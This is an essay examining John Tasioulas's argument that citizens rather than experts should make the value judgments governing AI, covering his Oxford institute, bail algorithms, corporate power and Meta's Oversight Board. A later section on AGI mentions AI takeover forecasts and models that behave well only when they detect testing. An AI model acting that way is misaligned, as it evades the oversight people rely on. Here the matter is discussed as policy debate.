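# John Tasioulas on AI, Democracy and Citizen Participation in AI Governance

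## Tasioulas and the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI

John Tasioulas is a Greek-Australian moral and legal philosopher who was the first director of the Institute for Ethics in AI at the University of Oxford, from October 2020 to September 2025. He argues that the contested decisions about artificial intelligence, such as which systems to build and where to use them, are largely value judgments. He concludes that companies, universities and governments should inform the public of the technical facts, and that the public should then make the moral judgments itself.

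He put the claim in nearly those words in the University of Oxford's *Embedding philosophy in the ethics of AI*, a profile from his years as director. In it, he worries that technology corporations will treat their technical expertise as a licence to decide the technology's direction. He also said that if he had unlimited funding, he would spend it on digital literacy and on a better informed, more engaged public. His claim depends on such a public, because people who have not learned the facts can still vote on AI but cannot make the informed judgment he relies on.

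Tasioulas came to AI from the philosophy of law. He grew up in Australia, the son of Greek migrants who had not reached secondary school, and took degrees in philosophy and law at the University of Melbourne. A Rhodes scholarship brought him to Oxford, where he wrote a doctorate on moral relativism under the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, according to *John Tasioulas*, a biography on the website of Schmidt Sciences, one of his later funders. He then lectured in Glasgow from 1992, was a fellow of Corpus Christi College, Oxford, from 1998, and held chairs at University College London from 2011 and King's College London from 2014, according to *John Tasioulas* by the University of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy.

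His best-known work from those years concerns punishment and human rights. He defends a communicative theory of punishment, in which punishment aims to convey censure to the wrongdoer, and unusually, he makes room in it for mercy. On human rights, he takes what philosophers call the orthodox view, that these are moral rights people have simply because they are human. The rival view defines human rights by a political role, for instance as triggers for international intervention. Tasioulas grounds human rights in several distinct human interests together with equal human dignity.

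Some of this carries over into his work on AI. If a criminal sentence communicates something, it matters who passes it. He argues that a merciful sentence from a machine would convey a different message from the same sentence given by a judge who can feel for the defendant. His approach to AI, which he calls humanistic ethics, likewise combines a plurality of values, the value of procedures as well as outcomes, and participation.

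### What he means by democracy

The judge example comes from *The classical key to the AI revolution*, an essay Tasioulas wrote for Engelsberg Ideas. The essay also contains his fullest short statement of what democracy is. He calls his conception classical democracy and defines it as collective self-government by free and equal citizens who deliberate and decide together on matters of the common good. He argues that it does better than other systems at delivering goods such as peace, fairly shared prosperity and the protection of rights, and that it affirms citizens' dignity by letting them take part in ruling themselves.

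The conception draws on *Demopolis*, a book by Josiah Ober, a Stanford scholar of ancient Athens. Ober takes Athens as his historical model and concludes that democracy and liberalism are separate, though many modern states combine them. On this account, a society can execute criminals, ban abortion, establish a state religion or outlaw offensive speech and still be democratic. Tasioulas does not recommend any of these measures, and he leaves open whether liberal democracy is the better form. But he does not accept bare majority rule. He holds that citizens must be free to speak on political matters, that they need education and information, and that poverty or ill health must not shut them out of politics.

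Technocracy is rule by experts or officials who do not answer to citizens for the values they apply. Tasioulas uses the category broadly, citing central bankers and supreme court judges as examples of an unaccountable elite that filters the options before citizens can choose among them. He borrows the saying that experts should be "on tap, not on top", meaning that they should inform decisions but not make them.

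Including judges is awkward because in many countries courts protect political speech against a hostile majority, and political speech is one of Tasioulas's own conditions for democracy. If courts may not rule out options, the majority has to uphold those conditions itself, and he does not explain in the essay how it would do so. A liberal democrat will probably see this as the main drawback of separating democracy from liberalism.

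Deliberation is informed discussion in which citizens give one another reasons before they decide. Tasioulas rejects a proposal that would not require deliberation, in which an AI system would gather every citizen's preferences and pick the option with the most support. He objects first that democracy depends on people's considered judgments about the common good, which are different from preferences. Even if a system could detect those judgments, nothing would ensure that people had formed them in informed debate with others as equals. The citizens also would not have decided anything together, so nobody would be accountable for the result.

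### The gift and the institute

The institute began with a £150 million gift to Oxford in 2019 from Stephen Schwarzman, chairman and co-founder of the investment firm Blackstone. In *Interview with John Tasioulas*, on the American Philosophical Association's blog, Tasioulas called it the largest single donation that Oxford had received since the Renaissance. The gift was to house nearly all of the university's humanities departments in one new building, along with a programme of music, theatre and poetry and the new institute, which belongs to the Faculty of Philosophy.

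Oxford named the institute's first academic team in 2020. It consisted of Tasioulas, two associate professors, two postdoctoral fellows and two doctoral students. Tasioulas already made his main claim in his statement in *Inaugural academic team appointed to Oxford University's Institute for Ethics in AI*, published by TORCH, the university's humanities research centre. He said that regulation of AI is ultimately a matter for democratic decision, and that experts on ethics can improve the deliberation that comes before it. He used the pandemic as an example. "Following the science" could never be enough, he said, because science can predict what a policy will do but cannot determine how a society should distribute risk or how much prosperity it should give up for health.

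Carissa Véliz, one of the two associate professors, said in the same announcement that the institute aimed at research "completely independent from the pressures of Big Tech". Tasioulas later told the Blog of the APA that the institute's members hold established university posts and do not depend on temporary grants that a funder can decline to renew. This should protect a professor's choice of topic fairly well. It offers less protection to work that does depend on a grant, as the institute's largest project on democracy under Tasioulas did.

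Asked in the same 2022 interview what success would look like, Tasioulas said that real success would be some contribution to preserving and advancing a genuine democratic culture, in which informed publics deliberate about AI, climate change and nuclear proliferation. He denied that philosophers have any political authority to decide these questions, but said they can help improve public argument, if only by modelling civil discussion and encouraging the idea that disagreements about values are partly open to reason. It would be hard to tell whether any institute had achieved this kind of success.

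### Democracy in the institute's work

In February 2023 Oxford announced that Tasioulas had won a senior fellowship from AI2050, a programme of Schmidt Futures. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, founded that philanthropic initiative with Wendy Schmidt. The grant paid for a three-year project with Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale who argues for much more participatory forms of democracy. The University of Oxford's *Oxford philosopher launches project to explore the ethics of AI* lists three of the questions they set themselves:

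- whether the age of AI has created a need for new human rights
- whether people can develop AI tools that make democracy more authentically participatory
- whether there should be a right to have humans take the decisions in certain domains

Only the second question is about democracy itself. The other two belong to the theory of human rights, which Tasioulas has worked on for longer, and the division reflects the two scholars' expertise. Landemore connected the two subjects in her statement on the award, saying that ethics has to address collective, political questions as well as individual ones, and that an ethical AI will likely be a more democratic AI. Tasioulas and Landemore also presented the project as a counterweight to the data-driven and quantitative conceptions of ethics that they thought were dominant in the AI field.

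The institute also brought in people working on the same problem from other traditions. At a colloquium between mid-2023 and early 2024, Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology at the University of Vienna, asked what it would mean to democratise AI. According to the abstract the institute posted, his answer draws on republicanism, the tradition in political philosophy that defines freedom as non-domination, or not living under someone else's arbitrary power. He argued that AI should serve the common good and that its development should be more participatory, with education and regulation to make that possible.

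Coeckelbergh thus came close to Tasioulas's position, though he started from the republican concern about the danger of being at another's mercy rather than from the dignity of citizens who rule themselves. The other participants covered the two areas where the argument most needs support. Zeynep Pamuk, an Oxford political theorist, had written a book on how a democratic society should use science. Isabelle Ferreras, a sociologist and then a visiting fellow at the institute, works on democracy inside companies and proposes that firms have two governing chambers, one for investors and one for workers.

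### The Lyceum Project

The largest public event took place on 20 June 2024 in Athens, at a conservatory near the site of Aristotle's school, the Lyceum. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Lyceum Project* reports that over 440 people attended, including members of the Greek public. The institute organised the conference with Stanford's centre for human-centred AI, the Greek research centre Demokritos and the World Human Forum. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and the Cosmos Institute supported it.

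Organisers had announced the aim that March. In *The Lyceum Project* (2024), on the Blog of the APA, they complained that utilitarian and rights-based thinking had often dominated the ethics of AI and had crowded out Aristotle's ideas about the good human life. Their criticism of rights-based thinking is consistent with the views of Tasioulas, the human rights theorist who led the project. He grounds rights partly in human interests, so his theory first needs some account of what is good for people.

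Three days before the event, Ober and Tasioulas (2024) argued in the white paper *AI Ethics with Aristotle* that Aristotle's approach to ethics offers the most compelling framework for dealing with AI. They rejected the idea that a new technology requires people to start ethics from scratch. They treated AI systems as "intelligent tools" without moral standing comparable to that of humans, and called informed, participatory democratic control the chief political means of making AI serve human good.

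The two men presented the paper on a philosophers' panel. Other speakers included Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office; Yuval Shany, a former chair of the UN Human Rights Committee; and the computer scientist Constantine Daskalakis. Six early-career researchers also gave papers. The event was a conference rather than a citizens' assembly. The public mostly listened, though the organisers asked guests for their thoughts at the end of the day.

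Brendan McCord, who chairs the Cosmos Institute and was one of the event's backers, differed from Tasioulas in emphasis when he spoke there. In his remarks, published as *Tool or Tyrant*, he called for joining an Aristotelian ethics to a renewed defence of liberal freedom. Tasioulas designed his theory of classical democracy so that it does not depend on liberalism.

In his speech at *The Lyceum Project*, the Greek prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis (2024), observed that a few very large companies drive the technology for profit and benefit from moving fast. He said that states that see AI as a weapon against rivals have no reason to pause either. He agreed with the white paper that AI is a tool, and "not a citizen". He said he would love to see the event become an annual global gathering in Athens and promised his full support and that of his advisory committee on AI. Tasioulas was already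 a member of that committee, as the Greek news site iefimerida noted in *PM Mitsotakis at AI conference*.

The prime minister offered support but gave no date or budget. Tasioulas hoped the conference would lead to more work in Greece, and he continued to make his argument in the Greek press. That September, the magazine LiFO interviewed him on technology, democracy and Aristotle in *«Με ανησυχεί που οι νέοι χάνουν την πίστη τους στη δημοκρατία»* (2024). The headline quotes his worry that young people are losing faith in democracy.

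### After Tasioulas

Tasioulas resigned as director in September 2025. In November, *Sexual harassment at Oxford (a continuing saga, alas)* (2025), a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, noted that he had recently stepped down and linked to a press article that mentioned him. He denies the allegations and said he would take legal action.

Late in 2025 the university appointed Edward Harcourt, an Oxford philosopher who works on ethics and the philosophy of mind, as interim director for 12 months. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Professor Edward Harcourt MBE appointed Director* lists his interests as how design choices reflect human values and what AI can teach us about being human. It also mentions his plans for closer relations with government and private enterprise, but does not mention democracy. He was still interim director in March 2026, when he argued in *Ethics-washing and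 Us-washing* (Harcourt, 2026) that criticism of AI can become a way of hiding our own responsibility for the values these systems embody. By August the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Institute team* listed him as director rather than interim director, and no longer listed Tasioulas.

None of the short research profiles on that team page mentions democracy. That omission slightly overstates the change, since Véliz is still there and her book *Privacy Is Power*, from the institute's first year, treats privacy as important for democracy. But most of the visible work on the subject is now in the Accelerator Fellowship Programme, which brings outside thinkers to Oxford for projects on AI ethics.

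The programme dates from Tasioulas's time as director. Harcourt announced its launch in a post dated 3 March 2025 on the Institute for Ethics in AI's *AI Ethics at Oxford Blog*, six months before the change of director. Nelson and Shany, who had both spoken in Athens, were among the programme's first four senior fellows.

By October 2026 the Accelerator Fellowship Programme also listed Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, who is working on digital democracy, and Marietje Schaake, whose argument about a corporate "tech coup" Tasioulas had cited in his Engelsberg essay. Both joined after the inaugural group, but it is unclear from the list whether they joined before he left. Their subjects certainly interested him, and he had pointed to Taiwan's experiments in wider participation as something to learn from. The continuity is clearer for Ferreras, who was a visiting fellow under Tasioulas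 and is now an accelerator fellow.

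## Why he says experts should not decide alone

Tasioulas makes his case for leaving these judgments to citizens across several essays, never as a formal argument. Put in order, it has five steps:

1. People choose the course AI takes. No law of technology fixes it in advance.
2. Every such choice rests on ethical values, whether or not the people making it notice.
3. Those values are plural and often incommensurable: several options can be acceptable while no common measure ranks one as best. No calculation can therefore produce the one right answer.
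4. Somebody must therefore choose.
5. Citizens should do the choosing, because democracies tend to decide better and because taking part affirms people's standing as equals.

Experts stay "on tap, not on top" throughout, because the values are not theirs to settle for everyone else.

### Choices and the values behind them

Tasioulas begins his argument by replying to Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, whose book *The Coming Wave* (2023) likens AI to a wave rolling towards us. Suleyman argues that a useful technology gets cheaper and easier to use until it spreads everywhere. In *To the shoemakers and the ship-builders*, an essay on the Nuffield Foundation's website, Tasioulas answers that what people did with steam and nuclear power depended on their values and on who held power, and that both could have been different. Ober and Tasioulas add that talk of inevitability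 often hides who is choosing.

This works against fatalism, but people can collectively choose a course that none of them can stop alone. Suleyman also worries about this problem, and much of his book is about how to contain the technology. If companies in several countries are racing to build a system, voters in one country may decide who builds it but not whether it gets built.

The second step depends on a broad idea of ethics. In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, an essay for the journal *Daedalus*, Tasioulas (2022) complains that people in AI reduce ethics to fairness, personal conduct, or rules that no law enforces. Fairness requires a police force to fix facial recognition that works badly on darker-skinned people, but ethics also covers whether the police should use it at all, given people's right to privacy.

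Ober and Tasioulas argue that the benefits of AI are an ethical matter too. They recall an Oxford lecture in which Demis Hassabis, another founder of DeepMind, described using AI to predict the structure of proteins and turned to "ethical issues" only near the end. They reply that the lecture had been about ethics from the start, since health and scientific understanding are among the great human goods. They do not consider economic growth an ultimate value, because selling addictive drugs can raise it.

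### The quarrel with Stuart Russell

The third step would fail if some formula could weigh all these values, because experts could then apply it themselves. Tasioulas finds a candidate in *Human Compatible* (2019), a book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about keeping AI under human control. He reads Russell as assuming preference-based utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that most fulfils people's preferences overall. Ethics then becomes a matter of prediction and optimisation, the kind of work AI scientists already do. Tasioulas called this outlook "crude" in his University of Oxford profile.

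Tasioulas's first main objection is that adding up preferences can override a person's rights. If enough Romans enjoy watching lions eat a few Christians, their enjoyment outweighs the victims' wish to live. His second is that preferences are a poor foundation, since they may be racist or ill-informed, or people may have lowered them to fit oppressive circumstances. Ethics has to address what we should prefer, a question he says Russell reaches only in the last few pages.

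Utilitarians can answer some of these objections. The economist John Harsanyi excluded sadistic preferences from the count, which deals with the Roman example. But harmless preferences can cause the same problem. If a million people would feel slightly safer with one suspect in jail, their combined comfort might outweigh his liberty. Tasioulas knows that philosophers have revised the theory, and he objects partly because Russell treats a disputed view as settled.

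Ober and Tasioulas also object that people cannot consider every option or sacrifice their own interests as impartially as utilitarianism asks. I give this objection less weight for machines, since they need not share these limits.

Even a complete refutation of utilitarianism would not establish incommensurability, because someone could believe in many values and still think those values have a correct ranking. Tasioulas relies on examples to support incommensurability. He says teaching may suit a person better than surgery, but we cannot assume that one profession is best for them, all things considered. Several may be good, with none worse than the others.

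### Three features of humanistic ethics

Tasioulas offers the three features of his humanistic ethics as an alternative to Russell's outlook.

Pluralism rules out basing AI ethics on a single concept, as well as on a single formula. Human rights cannot be the whole of AI ethics, because AI also harms the environment and because we value things, such as mercy, that nobody has a right to. Trustworthiness cannot be the whole either, because a system earns trust by respecting more basic values.

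The second feature is that procedures matter as well as outcomes. A cancer patient mostly wants the most accurate diagnosis, whoever or whatever makes it, but a defendant has reason to want more than an accurate sentence, including an explanation he can understand and a judge who answers for the decision. In his Engelsberg Ideas essay, Tasioulas gives the example of Lex Machina, which he says predicts the results of American patent cases as well as a top patent lawyer. It bases its predictions partly on the names of the judge and lawyers and the amount of money at stake. A court that copied these predictions might often reach the right result for reasons unrelated to the law.

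The third feature is participation. Tasioulas thinks a good life consists largely in doing worthwhile things well, not just in pleasure or satisfied preferences, which a government could in principle supply by putting a happiness drug in the water. He therefore doubts that a basic income could make up for the loss of work. He applies the same idea to politics, where people value governing themselves as well as being governed well.

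### Who should decide about bail?

Tasioulas's best example of a decision that looks technical is bail, which he discusses in his criticism of *Noise* (2021). In that book, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein examine unwanted variation in human judgment and recommend algorithms as one way to reduce it. Tasioulas says they treat bail as basically a prediction of whether the accused will abscond or reoffend. That leaves out how serious the charge is and how detention would affect anyone who depends on the accused.

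Suppose a tool correctly gives two defendants a 20 per cent chance of absconding or reoffending. One is charged with shoplifting and is raising two small children alone, while the other is charged with serious assault and has no dependants. Few people would conclude that the court must treat them alike because the prediction is the same.

Choosing the cut-off is also a value judgment. Of every hundred defendants with that score, about eighty would come to trial and commit no offence before then. A court that detains all hundred locks up those eighty to stop the other twenty. A statistician can supply these numbers, but whether detaining all hundred is acceptable depends on how much liberty we would give up for how much safety. Values also affect what the tool predicts, since someone has to decide whether a minor offence counts as reoffending.

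Tasioulas's principles suggest a way to divide the job, though he does not assign the parts himself. Statisticians would estimate the risk and report how often their estimates are wrong. Citizens would decide, through law and after public debate, which considerations count and roughly how much risk justifies detention. A judge would then apply those standards to the person in court and give reasons.

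Tasioulas leaves more to the judge, arguing that much of what looks like noise may be acceptable variation between reasonable decisions. I find this less convincing for bail than for careers. Choosing among good careers lets me shape my own life, but a judge has no similar claim to express his character by detaining me. A defendant who got the stricter judge can fairly ask why that should have mattered. Tasioulas acknowledges this demand for like treatment and says that no balance between consistency and discretion is guaranteed to be best, but a public rule would at least give the defendant a better answer than chance.

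### Why citizens?

The weak point is the move from the fourth step to the fifth. Incommensurability means that somebody has to choose, but it doesn't settle who should. If three bail rules are all acceptable, a panel of judges, a minister or a lottery could pick any of them, and the choice wouldn't be a mistake.

It also limits his first reason for choosing citizens. Where no option is better than the others, nobody can choose better than anyone else, so democracy's supposed advantage in making decisions can only help earlier, when people are ruling out the bad options.

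There is evidence for that advantage, but it is rather indirect. Ober and Tasioulas cite research linking democracy to economic growth and respect for human rights. They also cite findings that no modern democracy has had a famine and that democracies tend not to fight one another. These findings mostly compare democracies with other regimes. Modern democracies elect representatives, and many leave important decisions to courts and central banks, bodies that Tasioulas criticises. So the findings are a good reason to prefer elected government to dictatorship, but they provide little evidence about whether citizens would govern AI better than regulators who answer to an elected government.

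The two men support more direct participation by drawing on ancient Athens and an argument of Aristotle's. He thought a large and varied group could beat a few experts, just as a potluck dinner can beat a meal from one host, because everyone brings something different. That seems plausible on subjects such as work or schooling, where ordinary experience is relevant, but less so on the inner workings of an AI system, where most people would have nothing to contribute.

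They also say that there is no class of experts on ethical questions. They do believe that ethics has objective truths and that people can cultivate practical wisdom, and they accept that some citizens are wiser or more virtuous than others. But they argue that everyone eligible for citizenship can reason well enough about public matters, and that letting experts filter the options treats adults like children. They add that this equal standing helps to make a democratic decision legitimate even when the result is worse than it could have been, or in some ways unjust.

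The argument depends mainly on the premise of equal standing. Someone who rejects that premise could accept the first four steps and still want a wise commission to decide. A more moderate critic could accept the premise but say that an equal vote is enough, provided the people we elect can appoint and dismiss experts. Ober and Tasioulas find that too passive, and even say that most members of today's democracies are not truly citizens. To support that, they need the further claim that taking part in government is part of a good life. People who would rather spend their evenings on music or their children may well disagree.

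### The charge against "safety"

Tasioulas thinks that talk of AI safety has helped to keep citizens out of AI governance. In November 2023 the British government held its first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, with 27 governments and the heads of leading AI companies. Days later he wrote about it for The Conversation with Landemore and the computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt. They did not dismiss the possibility of AI running amok, but they argued that the summit's theme exaggerated the risk of extinction from AI relative to climate change, nuclear war, and other harms from AI such as discrimination and lost jobs. They also argued that the theme risked presenting regulation as a set of technical problems for experts in industry and government to solve.

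They then conceded that these worries had proved "somewhat misplaced". The declaration that the governments signed also covered human rights, fairness and privacy, among much else, and rival factions had been able to meet under the neutral heading of "safety". They welcomed China's presence and the companies' agreement to let outsiders examine their systems. They called the values in the declaration a highly unstructured list that still had to be interpreted and ranked, and they wanted wide public participation in that work.

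Criticism of the safety framing is harsher in the later texts. In the 2024 white paper, Ober and Tasioulas compare this framing to product regulation, where everyone agrees on the goal and only the technical work remains. In the Nuffield essay, Tasioulas says that talk of safety and existential risk has done much to limit democratic control over AI, because it favours discussion among experts and pushes ordinary people's experience aside.

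The Bletchley summit only partly supports this claim. The UK government counted about 150 participants, including civil society leaders. That is a small and select group, but an international summit on almost any subject would have a similar one. Showing that the word "safety" shaped the guest list would require a comparison with summits on other themes, which Tasioulas does not offer.

A serious reply to the charge itself is that some decisions about AI depend on facts that very few people can judge, such as whether a model behaves well only because it has detected that it is being tested. Almost everyone agrees that human extinction would be terrible, so much of the dispute is about how likely it is. The bail case doesn't help much here, because courts can compare predictions about released defendants with what those defendants went on to do, but nobody can check experts' predictions about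 an AI takeover against past cases.

But even if the experts all agreed that a new system had a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone and a good chance of curing several diseases, whether to build it would be a question about what risks some people may impose on others. I don't see why a computer scientist's answer to that should count for more than a nurse's. Extinction is as public a concern as there could be, so Tasioulas has a good complaint against safety experts who decide alone, but a much weaker one against putting safety first.

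Others who worry about catastrophe have themselves linked it to democracy. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio warned in the Journal of Democracy that a few people controlling superhuman AI would have so much power that it would contradict the principle of democracy.

### His doubts about AGI

In the 2022 essay, Tasioulas gave three reasons for focusing on narrow AI, meaning systems that do limited tasks such as recognising faces. He seriously doubted that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would emerge "within any realistically foreseeable time frame". He thought that discussions of AGI used a poor notion of intelligence, which covers choosing how to achieve goals but not judging the goals themselves. He also thought that AGI often distracted people from more immediate questions.

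By 2024 he had softened the first point. He and Ober wrote that it would be foolhardy for anyone, "not least humanities scholars", to declare in advance what AI could never do. But they still called existential risk "seriously over-hyped" compared with more concrete and imminent problems.

The original doubt is less convincing now. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback who had just joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. Wells (2026) reported in *Driverless* that he began by saying he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By takeover he meant that AI systems pursue goals and make the decisions, and humans who want to stop them cannot. He also wants AI labs to halt their work on algorithms "right now", Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.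 Nichols (2026), in *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, reported that he doesn't expect a slowdown and thinks AI itself will speed up AI research.

Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, said at the same event that superintelligence is closer than expected and that we do not know how to keep it under control. These are forecasts, and other experts may put the odds much lower. But Tasioulas set AGI aside because he saw it as beyond any foreseeable horizon, and people who helped build the field now talk about it arriving within a few years.

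His other arguments for giving existential risk less weight don't solve this problem. He and Ober ask whether a true AGI could be so morally obtuse as to wipe out humanity to make paper clips. Perhaps it couldn't, if "true" intelligence includes moral understanding. But a takeover in Christiano's sense requires only systems that pursue goals and that we can't stop, whether or not we call them true AGI. They also say that fear of extinction often depends on utilitarianism, or on giving people thousands of years from now the same weight as the living. But a risk within three years threatens people alive today, who matter on almost any moral view.

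So his ranking of the risks does depend on the doubt, and I think he would need a new argument to keep that ranking. One could still say that AGI gets too much attention. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, say they take long-term risks seriously but that today's highly capable models already need urgent governance. That argument doesn't require AGI to be far off.

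Informed public debate takes time, and how much time he can allow for it also depends on the doubt. Tom Davidson, who studies AGI at the research group Forethought, says in the European Center for Populism Studies' interview *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power* that the crucial question is whether democracies can build institutions able to govern AI before the changes it brings outrun them. If Christiano is roughly right about the timing, officials will have to make some decisions before any citizens' process is ready and answer to the public afterwards.

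Most of the five-step argument still holds, including the bail example, the objections to Russell, and the claim that technical knowledge gives nobody authority over other people's values. If anything, shorter timelines make that claim more urgent. In *AI's existential crisis* (October 2026), Mittelstadt and Wachter argued that AI companies now warn of existential risks from their own technology, and that the public, which funds it, should demand more than promises of economic growth.

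The first step, that people choose the course AI takes, is the exception because it would no longer be true after an AI takeover. Anyone who wants citizens to make these choices therefore has their own reason to treat keeping control of AI as a high priority.

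## Corporate power and democratic control

To decide how people use AI, citizens need the power to overrule the companies that build it. Tasioulas thinks they are losing that power. In his 2022 essay, he observes that a few technology giants pay for most AI research, choose its direction and set its "prevalent moral tone". In his Engelsberg Ideas essay, he goes further and argues that technology companies are usurping the functions of the democratic state.

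That essay is undated, but it was online by October 2025. It refers to Marietje Schaake's *The Tech Coup*, published in September 2024, as a recent book. Tasioulas left his post as director in Oxford a year later, and the author note still gives him that title, so he probably published the essay before he left. Engelsberg Ideas released an audio version on 4 December 2025.

Schaake, a Dutch former member of the European Parliament, uses "tech coup" for the shift of power from governments to companies. Tasioulas adopts her diagnosis and identifies two kinds of usurpation. First, companies do things that belong to government when they hold vast stores of data, run digital infrastructure, and play a part in national security, law enforcement, elections and border control. Second, they have what he calls "de facto governing power", the power to set standards that bind others in practice, without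 public authority. His examples are Meta's rules on what people may post and the risk-assessment tools that companies make for bail decisions. He also blames governments for failing to do these jobs themselves or to regulate the companies that do them.

The bail example is the weaker of the two. New America's *Meta’s Mandate-Free Governance* contrasts Facebook, which nobody authorized to govern its users, with a security firm that a state hires in wartime. A bail tool is more like the hired firm, because a court chose to adopt it and a legislature can forbid it.

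Tasioulas says that companies are setting standards that accountable governments should set. This claim is harder to apply to Meta's rules on speech, because few democrats want a government deciding which lawful posts people may see. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about what to show in its feed as constitutionally protected speech. If the state may not write these rules, Meta can't have usurped the state's power to write them. Tasioulas can reply that he wants Meta to open its decisions to the people they affect, not hand them to a ministry. But then his complaint is about unaccountable power, which "usurpation" describes only loosely.

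In *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (Social Europe, 2026), the economist Piergiuseppe Fortunato makes a similar case about the companies behind the most advanced AI models. He argues that as hospitals, banks and public offices come to depend on those models, the companies' choices about design, price and access start to work like rules. He also thinks that big platforms and populist movements both dislike regulators and independent courts because these slow them down. This is awkward for Tasioulas, who counts some of those bodies as technocratic. If a democracy weakened them before citizens had an alternative, companies might face fewer constraints than they do now.

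### The ideological threat

Tasioulas also says that companies pursuing AGI have a strong incentive to spend money on propaganda that blurs the difference between humans and machines, such as talk of AI "assistants" and "friends". In his view, large language models find statistical patterns and lack anything like the human capacity to understand the world or to choose freely. He fears that if people lose sight of this, they will also lose their sense of their own dignity as democratic citizens.

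Tasioulas thinks the two threats reinforce each other. People who see human judgment as a poor substitute for a machine's will more readily let companies into new areas of life, and companies that gain power this way can spread that attitude.

Tasioulas now considers the familiar worry that AI spreads misinformation that tricks voters into supporting authoritarians "overblown". In 2022 he took misinformation more seriously, warning that AI-driven social media could damage public debate by spreading it. He now points to inequality instead. Total income in the United States rose by 61 per cent from 1980 to 2014, while the poorer half of the population gained only 1 per cent.

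Tasioulas offers no evidence that talk of AI friends has changed how people see their fellow citizens, so the feedback between the two threats remains a hypothesis. His argument also depends more than it needs to on what machines can't do. Ober and Tasioulas require only that citizens reason well enough about public matters. People can still meet that standard when a machine reasons better, just as they should keep the vote when a neighbour is cleverer. Tasioulas could credit AI with much more ability than he does and still object when a company treats people's judgment as obsolete.

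### Meta's Oversight Board

His main example is the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its decisions about content. Users who have exhausted Meta's own appeals process can appeal to the board, and Meta can also refer cases. According to the Oversight Board's *Improving how Meta treats people and communities around the world* (2024), its rulings on individual cases are binding unless carrying them out could break the law. The board also makes recommendations about Meta's wider rules. Meta funds the board and can disregard those recommendations, according to Geo News' *Facebook's 'supreme court' reflects on five years of mixed results*.

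Tasioulas asks why "a tiny and homogeneous expert body" of around two dozen people should specify a company's human-rights duties to users worldwide. He also objects that the board deals only with free speech. Meta affects other rights, including those of the content moderators, many of them in the Global South, who look at disturbing images every day for very low pay.

His more interesting argument is that this work is closer to legislating than to judging. A judge applies existing rules, but human-rights law leaves open much of what a company owes people. Several answers may be reasonable, and people in different places may have good reasons to prefer different ones. Choosing one means making a rule, and Tasioulas thinks the people who will live under it should help make it. He wants a broader range of stakeholders, rather than a small expert body, to deliberate and decide with help from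 AI tools. He doesn't explain how they would be selected or whether Meta would have to obey them. Meta tried something a little like this in 2022, when more than 6,000 people from 32 countries discussed bullying in virtual reality, but their conclusions were only advisory.

Tasioulas had already discussed the problem with Paolo Carozza, a board member, and Kate O'Regan, one of the board's trustees, at an event he chaired in November 2023. According to the Institute of Ethics in AI's *Brief Overview of the Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Carozza defended human rights as a shared vocabulary that puts human dignity at the centre of the board's decisions. But he accepted that their claim to be universal often conflicts with local traditions, and that it is unclear how some treaty duties apply to companies. He wanted the board to adapt human-rights standards to its needs, which largely concedes Tasioulas's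 point, because adapting a standard involves some of the choices that Tasioulas wants the public to make.

Even so, Meta writes the rules that the board applies. Tuchtfeld (2021) quotes the board's charter, under which the board reviews whether decisions "were consistent with Facebook's content policies and values". In January 2025 Meta announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech, and the board could only criticise the changes afterwards. Tasioulas's argument therefore applies better to how Meta makes its rules than to who sits on the board. An assembly of users could write the rules, but someone would still have to judge whether a particular post broke them.

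The board can't judge many posts, either. In its first three years it received over 2.5 million appeals and took up 67 cases, about one for every 37,000 appeals.

His other two criticisms are only partly right. The members come from "geographically, culturally, and professionally diverse backgrounds", according to *The Meta Oversight Board’s Human Rights Future*, so they are homogeneous mainly in being experts. The board also looks at more than free speech, and in June 2026 it raised due-process concerns about how Meta deactivates accounts (MediaPost, *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*, 2026). The moderators' pay and working conditions still fall outside its remit. Tasioulas doubts that a more democratic body would have accepted that limit, but this is a guess, since users may care more about their own posts than about moderators' conditions. Users might also vote to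 silence unpopular minorities, which is a good reason not to let them override some human-rights standards.

The Oversight Board defends itself in *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, a report on its first five years. It claims to have made Meta more transparent and accountable, but admits to "moments when hoped-for impact did not materialise". It says Meta has carried out, or is carrying out, 60 per cent of its recommendations. In Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, Turner (2026) calls the board an "industry-leading model of independent oversight".

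Both have an interest in saying so. Chu (2026), in *The Role of Quasi Judicial Oversight*, also credits the board with more transparency and public participation, but finds its independence limited and its jurisdiction narrow. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* is harsher, arguing that the board "exists at the whim of its creator". This dependence on Meta seems the most serious problem, and choosing different members wouldn't solve it. A citizens' assembly would be just as dependent if Meta could abolish it.

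### A voice for workers

Ober and Tasioulas also want employees to have more say in how companies are run, including how those companies use AI. They would like AI tools to help workers take part in management, whereas employers might otherwise use the same technology to watch them. Tasioulas thinks taking part in management would help politics too, because people who learn to reason together at work can use the skill as citizens.

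Their example is Germany, where workers elect half of the supervisory board in companies with more than 2,000 employees, although the shareholders' side has the casting vote. Separate works councils also have a say over technology that monitors staff. In *What Does Codetermination Do?* (2022), the economists Simon Jäger, Shakked Noy and Benjamin Schoefer reviewed the evidence on such systems and found that the effects on workers and firms were mostly nil or small and positive. These findings should reassure anyone who fears for the companies, but they also suggest that such systems transfer little power to workers.

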